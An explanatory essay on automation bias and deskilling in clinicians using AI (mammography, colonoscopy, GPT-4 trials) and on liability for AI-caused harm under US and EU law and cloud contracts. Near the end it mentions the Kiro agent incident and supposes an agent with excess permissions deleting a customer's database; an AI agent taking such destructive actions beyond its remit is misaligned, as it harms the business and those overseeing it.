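Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

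The last column below combines the published rates for 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, a radiologist who accepted all of them would have scored 70%. The less experienced radiologists scored lower than the advice they were checking, and the most experienced scored only slightly higher.

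These figures overstate the danger in an ordinary clinic, because wrong suggestions were far more common in the experiment than in working systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Every reading came with advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 cases with misleading advice the radiologists would have rated correctly without it.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes did make that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, apparently because they took the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but missed cancers are the mistakes a hospital most wants a second reader to catch.

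Experience sometimes protects doctors from being misled by an AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI alarms. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

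Software can also make readers hurry. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test on mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers, in which AI support cut the average time for a double reading from 21 seconds to 13. Specificity rose by 28%, but sensitivity fell by 7%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, suggested that doctors may also defer to the software because agreeing can feel less risky than overruling it and perhaps having to defend a wrong decision.

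Doctors may still do better with software than without it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, so readers would gain on average from any AI that was right more than about 26% of the time. But they could gain on average and still miss many of the AI's errors. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that people and AI reliably correct each other.

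### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A doctor can serve as a fallback only while she can still do the job without the software. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that had started using a program to mark suspected polyps. The program switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres adopted the program with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off.

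The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

Something else that changed at the same time might explain the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to the Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower odds of detection after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for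 every other difference.

Two further results make it less certain that the doctors lost skill. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the program was on, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). That is also below the original 28.4%, which would be expected if a heavier workload or different patients had lowered detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. The Polish researchers, replying to published letters, describe their work as generating a hypothesis that trials should test (reply published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

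A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss in polyp detection. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before the AI period, 39.5% during it and 36.3% afterwards. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly from the first period to the last.

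Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may search less carefully while they have the software and return to searching carefully when they lose it. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a small decline in detecting them, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. If the effect is real but temporary, it would still matter on the day a hospital's software failed, because the doctors would not have had time to recover.

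### Doctors and patients with language models

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Half of the doctors had GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. Their median score for reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the other doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

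The doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea or rejected good suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. It also used six written cases and a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, was more encouraging. It tested 92 doctors on choosing tests and treatments and making other decisions about patient care, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it.

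Warning doctors about the software's weaknesses may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received suggestions with deliberate, serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse. In another experiment, the same bad advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, so a second human opinion can also mislead a doctor who reads it before forming her own.

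Patients are in a weaker position to check a chatbot. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but participants named one far less often, so many missed a correct answer they had been shown. Others left out important details. Two people who lacked the medical knowledge to recognise dangerous advice described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One was told to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

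### What caution can cost

If a network is better than the people who check it, some patients will be harmed because a person overruled it. Others will be harmed while they wait for the check. Suppose that 20,000 people need screening for a disease and 200 of them have it. A network checked by radiologists finds 95% of cases among the people screened, but the radiologists have time for only half of the 20,000, so the programme finds 95 of the 200 cases. The network alone finds only 85% of cases but can screen everyone, so it finds 170. These numbers are invented, but specialist shortages do occur, as with eye specialists in Thailand.

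This argument is strongest when the alternative to a network is no timely care, and weaker when a hospital has enough staff. It also depends on evidence that the network does better than the available doctors with the patients it will be used for, which GPT-4's score of 92% on six written cases does not provide.

Defenders of the check reply that averages can hide the worst failures. The chest X-ray network that missed almost every case of fluid in the lungs at Stanford had a respectable AUC there. Radiologists also make mistakes, but different radiologists tend to make different ones, while every copy of a network makes the same one. A bad software update could reach hundreds of hospitals on the same day. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Tucker described the two sides as "who cares if more cancer is identified" and the worry that a biased AI could make mistakes "at a massive scale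 if left unsupervised".

The reply is right about networks, but it assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the network's. Reviewers who have seen the network's output lose much of their ability to catch its mistakes. Suppose a network misses 10 of 100 cancers. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, readers without the AI's prompts would find about seven of those ten, and readers with the prompts would find about four.

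Reviewers also see one patient at a time, which makes a widespread failure hard to recognise. Doctors could dismiss any false alarm from Epic's original sepsis alert, but researchers learned how many cases it missed only by studying thousands of hospital stays. Following up patients' outcomes works better against such errors than asking each doctor to be more vigilant. Regulators have so far agreed to remove the human check only for narrow tasks, such as referring patients with diabetic eye disease.

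### Which checks have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest in breast screening, where researchers have compared whole ways of working and counted the cancers each one found.

| Way of checking | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network sorts mammograms, one radiologist reads most and two read the riskiest | Large randomised trial in Sweden | 29% more cancers found, 44% fewer readings |
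| Network and radiologist read separately, then radiologists discuss what either flagged | ScreenTrustCAD, with all methods applied to the same women | One radiologist and the network did at least as well as two radiologists |
| Software supports a single radiologist | AI-STREAM, a prospective study in Korea | 13.8% more cancers found |
| Doctor consults a language model as she likes | Small trials on written cases | No clear gain in diagnosis, some gain in managing patients |
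| Doctors take a course on AI before using it | One trial with no untrained group | Wrong advice still misled them |
| Doctors regularly work without the software | None yet | Unknown |

Results from ordinary practice agree with the screening trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a German study of 463,094 women in which screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. In Denmark's programme, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

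Separate reading also prevents the network from swaying the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD read the images without knowing the network's result. Two radiologists with the network as a third reader found more cancers than the two radiologists alone. Separate reading saves less time than sorting does, because somebody must still read every image without help. A hospital could use separate reading elsewhere by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the software's.

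Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods when doctors work with the AI switched off, and measuring separately how well they perform with and without it. These are sensible precautions, but nobody has shown that they prevent a loss of skill. There is even less evidence outside medicine. Amazon made a second engineer's review compulsory after the Kiro incident, but it has published no figures on how many bad changes the reviewers stop.

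Any hospital can collect such figures. It can follow up the cases in which a doctor and the software disagreed, and count how many of the software's errors the doctor corrected and how many of its correct answers she overruled. This method misses cases in which both made the same error. To find those, the hospital has to track which of the patients it sent home later fell ill, as the Swedish researchers did when they counted interval cancers.

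## Who answers when a neural network causes harm?

When a neural network harms a patient, the doctor, the hospital, the software maker and the supplier of any model inside the software can all be liable. A patient who sues the software maker usually has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is hard when nobody can see how the network reached its answer. A revised European Union directive eases this burden for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, groups of healthcare providers asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices. Cloud companies limit their liability by contract, and customers usually get a discount on their bill after an outage instead of compensation for their losses.

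### Negligence and product defects

In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, gives the example of a nurse whose hospital has an AI tool for detecting sepsis. The tool scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if it predicts a risk of at least 25%. Before the hospital had the tool, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler risk calculator. Suppose a patient develops sepsis, the tool gives no alert, and the patient dies.

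His family could claim negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. They might argue that the nurse overlooked obvious symptoms, or that the hospital ended the old screening without testing the new tool on its own patients. A hospital is generally also liable for its employees' negligence.

In a product-defect claim, the maker can be liable even if it was careful. In the US, the claimant can argue that the product's design was dangerous, that a particular copy differed from the design, or that the product lacked a proper warning. Many states require a claimant who argues that the design was dangerous to show that a safer alternative was practical. American courts have disagreed about whether software by itself counts as a product.

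The supplier of the underlying model is the hardest of the four to hold responsible. A company may build a sepsis assistant on a language model that it rents from another company and cannot inspect. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many generative devices are built this way, which makes it difficult to attribute an error to the device itself.

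### Proving what went wrong

The missing sepsis alert could have several causes, each pointing to a different defendant.

| Possible cause | Likely defendant | Evidence the family would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model had learned to wait for an antibiotic order | Maker | Training data and tests on the model |
| A blood result reached the tool late | Hospital or supplier of the records system | Logs of what the tool received, and when |
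| The hospital had set the alert threshold too high | Hospital, or the maker if it recommended the setting | A record of the settings that day |
| The tool gave an alert that the nurse dismissed | Nurse and hospital | A log of alerts and responses |

HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* lists further questions, such as whether the developer or user could have foreseen the wrong output. A defendant can also blame the others, and the family may have to sue all of them to obtain the records.

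An opaque model makes the first row harder to prove, but not impossible. The family's expert can test the model without explaining every weight. She can run it again on the patient's data, add an antibiotic order and see whether the risk score jumps, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays. She needs the same version of the model and the same inputs, and a generative model may still give a different answer the second time. To show that a safer design was practical, she might propose better training data, but she would have to retrain the model on it to find out whether the new model would have produced the alert.

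A simpler model helps claimants only if they can see it. Epic's original sepsis alert was a logistic regression, which an expert could read in an afternoon, but the formula was proprietary. Secrecy is sometimes a bigger obstacle than complexity, and a court can remove that obstacle by ordering the company to disclose the model.

Even proof of a defect leaves the question of whether it caused the death. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients like this one survive with late treatment and 75 survive with early treatment. Of the 40 who die after late treatment, an earlier alert would have saved 15:

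chance that the alert would have saved him = (75 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 37.5%

US civil courts normally require proof that a failure more likely than not caused the harm, so the family could lose even though the tool failed. Some states allow a claim for the lost chance of survival. The same problem of proof arises when a doctor misses sepsis, and a readable model would not solve it.

### What courts have done so far

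Courts have decided few cases about AI, so *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) also covers cases about conventional software. Mello and Guha analysed more than 800 injury cases from inside and outside healthcare, according to Scope, Stanford Medicine's blog. They still described the signals from case law as "somewhat faint".

Some of the claims concerned software that hospitals use to manage care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a US appeals court in 2022 let a family pursue the argument that a badly designed ordering screen had delayed a patient's monitoring after surgery. Others concerned software inside a device. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences*, a software fault caused a heart monitor to overheat a catheter, which burned a patient's heart. A jury found the maker, which had known about the fault, liable. In a third kind of claim,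 a doctor followed a program's wrong advice. Courts mostly treated this as ordinary malpractice and asked whether a reasonable doctor would have done the same.

Engineers could identify the faults in the ordering screen and the heart monitor. A network that misses one tumour in 20 may have no comparable fault, because some errors are expected even when it works as designed. The TruDi lawsuits, in which two patients blame a navigation system for their strokes, may test how well claimants can separate a learned model's role in an injury from that of the rest of the device.

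Mello thinks that fear of such cases can harm patients. She told Scope, in an interview excerpted in Stanford FSI's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, that lawyers strongly warn clients about AI's liability risks, which could lead to overly conservative decisions. Stanford HAI (2024) adds in a policy brief on the review that older decision-support software has prevented injuries and malpractice claims, so courts might eventually regard refusing to use a good tool as harmful. This argument applies only to tools that have shown a benefit, and many authorised AI devices have never had a trial that measured one.

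### Is it safer to follow the software or overrule it?

A doctor can injure a patient by following wrong advice or by overruling right advice, but potential jurors do not judge the two equally. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist sued for missing a patient's brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether it had detected the abnormality.

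Mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% did so. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Penn State reports that mock jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when it had disagreed with the radiologist.

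Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them judge less harshly. One measure of this is the false discovery rate, the share of the software's alarms that are false. When the illness is rare, most alarms can be false even if the software is accurate, so a juror who knows the rate can see why a competent radiologist might dismiss an alarm.

How a radiologist uses AI also affects whether people hold them responsible for a mistake. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, again about a missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both, but nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading,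 compared with 53% after two. If the groups were of equal size, the real gap could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percentage points. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that the second reading takes more time but should reduce liability.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who followed or overruled an AI's advice. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

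None of these participants heard weeks of testimony or cross-examination, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. But if doctors expect juries to react this way, they have a legal reason to agree with the software whenever it raises an alarm, which makes them a weaker check on the software.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants the law to remove this pressure. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice. Such a law would let doctors use their judgement, but a very broad one could also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan. California instead requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when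 they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Makers of components can be liable too, so the supplier of a model built into a medical device could face a claim. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into its product is still liable for harm caused by its defects.

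The claimant must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive helps in three ways:

1. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
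3. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because the case is technically complex, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The directive's introductory text lists machine learning as a complex technology and gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The family in the sepsis example could then rely on test results showing that the tool often misses such cases, without having to identify which weights were responsible. They would still have to show that an earlier alert would probably have saved him.

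The maker also stays responsible for faults that its later updates introduce, which matters for a neural network because retraining can change its behaviour after the sale. A hospital that substantially modifies a model outside the maker's control could itself become liable as a manufacturer, although it is unclear how much retraining would count as a substantial modification.

Each country's negligence law still governs claims against a doctor or hospital for careless use. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier to prove, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025 because it expected no agreement. A patient harmed by a badly set threshold may therefore get help proving a claim against the maker but not against the hospital that chose the threshold.

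The new rules also depend on national laws, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a patient generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Products placed on the market before the deadline stay under the old 1985 rules, so for years hospitals will use some software covered by the old rules and some covered by the new ones.

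### The American dispute over generative AI

Doctors, hospitals and developers argued about responsibility in response to the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A small clinic cannot test a model whose training data it has never seen.

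*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sets out developers' concerns. The Chamber, the country's main business lobby, represents device makers, suppliers of foundation models, and some healthcare systems. It supports considering both a device's autonomy and the harm an error could cause, but opposes a new legal classification based on them. It wants tests of specific tasks instead of claims about general "competency", and requirements that rise gradually with risk. It warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

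The two sides' positions are partly compatible, since a developer could accept responsibility for testing and still want the tests to be proportionate. They conflict more over the human reviewer. The Chamber wants the FDA, when it assesses harm, to consider whether someone checks the software's output and how qualified that person is. This is reasonable if the check works, but if the reviewer seldom notices the software's errors, the developer would face lighter requirements because of a largely ineffective safeguard, and the reviewer could still face the malpractice claim.

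State law mainly determines who pays an injured patient, but the type of FDA review a device received affects which claims the patient can bring against its maker. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), premarket approval, the strictest type of review, protects a maker from many state-law claims. The 510(k) route, which most AI devices use and which relies on similarity to an existing device, generally does not. Stricter federal review could therefore make a device safer while leaving an injured patient with fewer ways to sue its maker.

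The AMA's October guidance on AI agents bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. In the sepsis example, the hospital would answer for the threshold if it could change it, and the maker would answer for a flaw that only the maker could have found. Later that month, the AMA published a liability framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause can require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, so the hospital may end up paying even when a court blames the software. The AMA's proposals are not binding, and its members would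 benefit from a smaller share of the liability.

### What cloud contracts leave uncovered

Cloud customers usually agree to limits on compensation before anything fails. Amazon promises in its standard terms that rented servers will be available 99.99% of the time each month. If availability falls below that, the customer can request a credit of 10% of the month's bill for the affected service, rising to 30% below 99% and 100% below 95%.

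Suppose an online shop pays $50,000 a month for its servers and loses $20,000 in sales for every hour it is offline. An outage of 15 hours in a 30-day month reduces availability to 97.9%:

credit = 30% × $50,000 = $15,000

lost sales = 15 × $20,000 = $300,000

The credit covers 5% of the loss. Amazon's general customer agreement excludes lost profits and caps the company's liability for other losses at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Google and Microsoft use similar limits. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and others can buy insurance, although business interruption policies often exclude the first several hours.

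The credit depends on whose mistake led to the outage, regardless of whether a neural network, an ordinary program or a person caused it. Amazon attributed the December 2025 interruption involving its Kiro agent to "user error", but the user was its own engineer. If a customer's engineer gives an agent too many permissions and the agent deletes the customer's database, the availability promise does not apply, because it excludes problems that result from the customer's actions. As companies let agents change their systems without approval, more of the possible losses will be excluded this way.

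Courts do not always enforce contractual limits on a vendor's liability. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which can override such a limit. Gross negligence is a much more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake. Few customers have losses large enough to justify such a lawsuit.

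Businesses cannot use European product law to recover losses such as lost sales, because only individuals can claim under the revised directive. American courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases. Injured patients, however, are not bound by the cloud contract, because they never agreed to it. If a hospital's scan-reading network runs on rented servers and an outage delays a stroke diagnosis, the patient can sue the hospital for having no adequate fallback. The hospital may then owe millions in damages and recover only a small part from the cloud provider.
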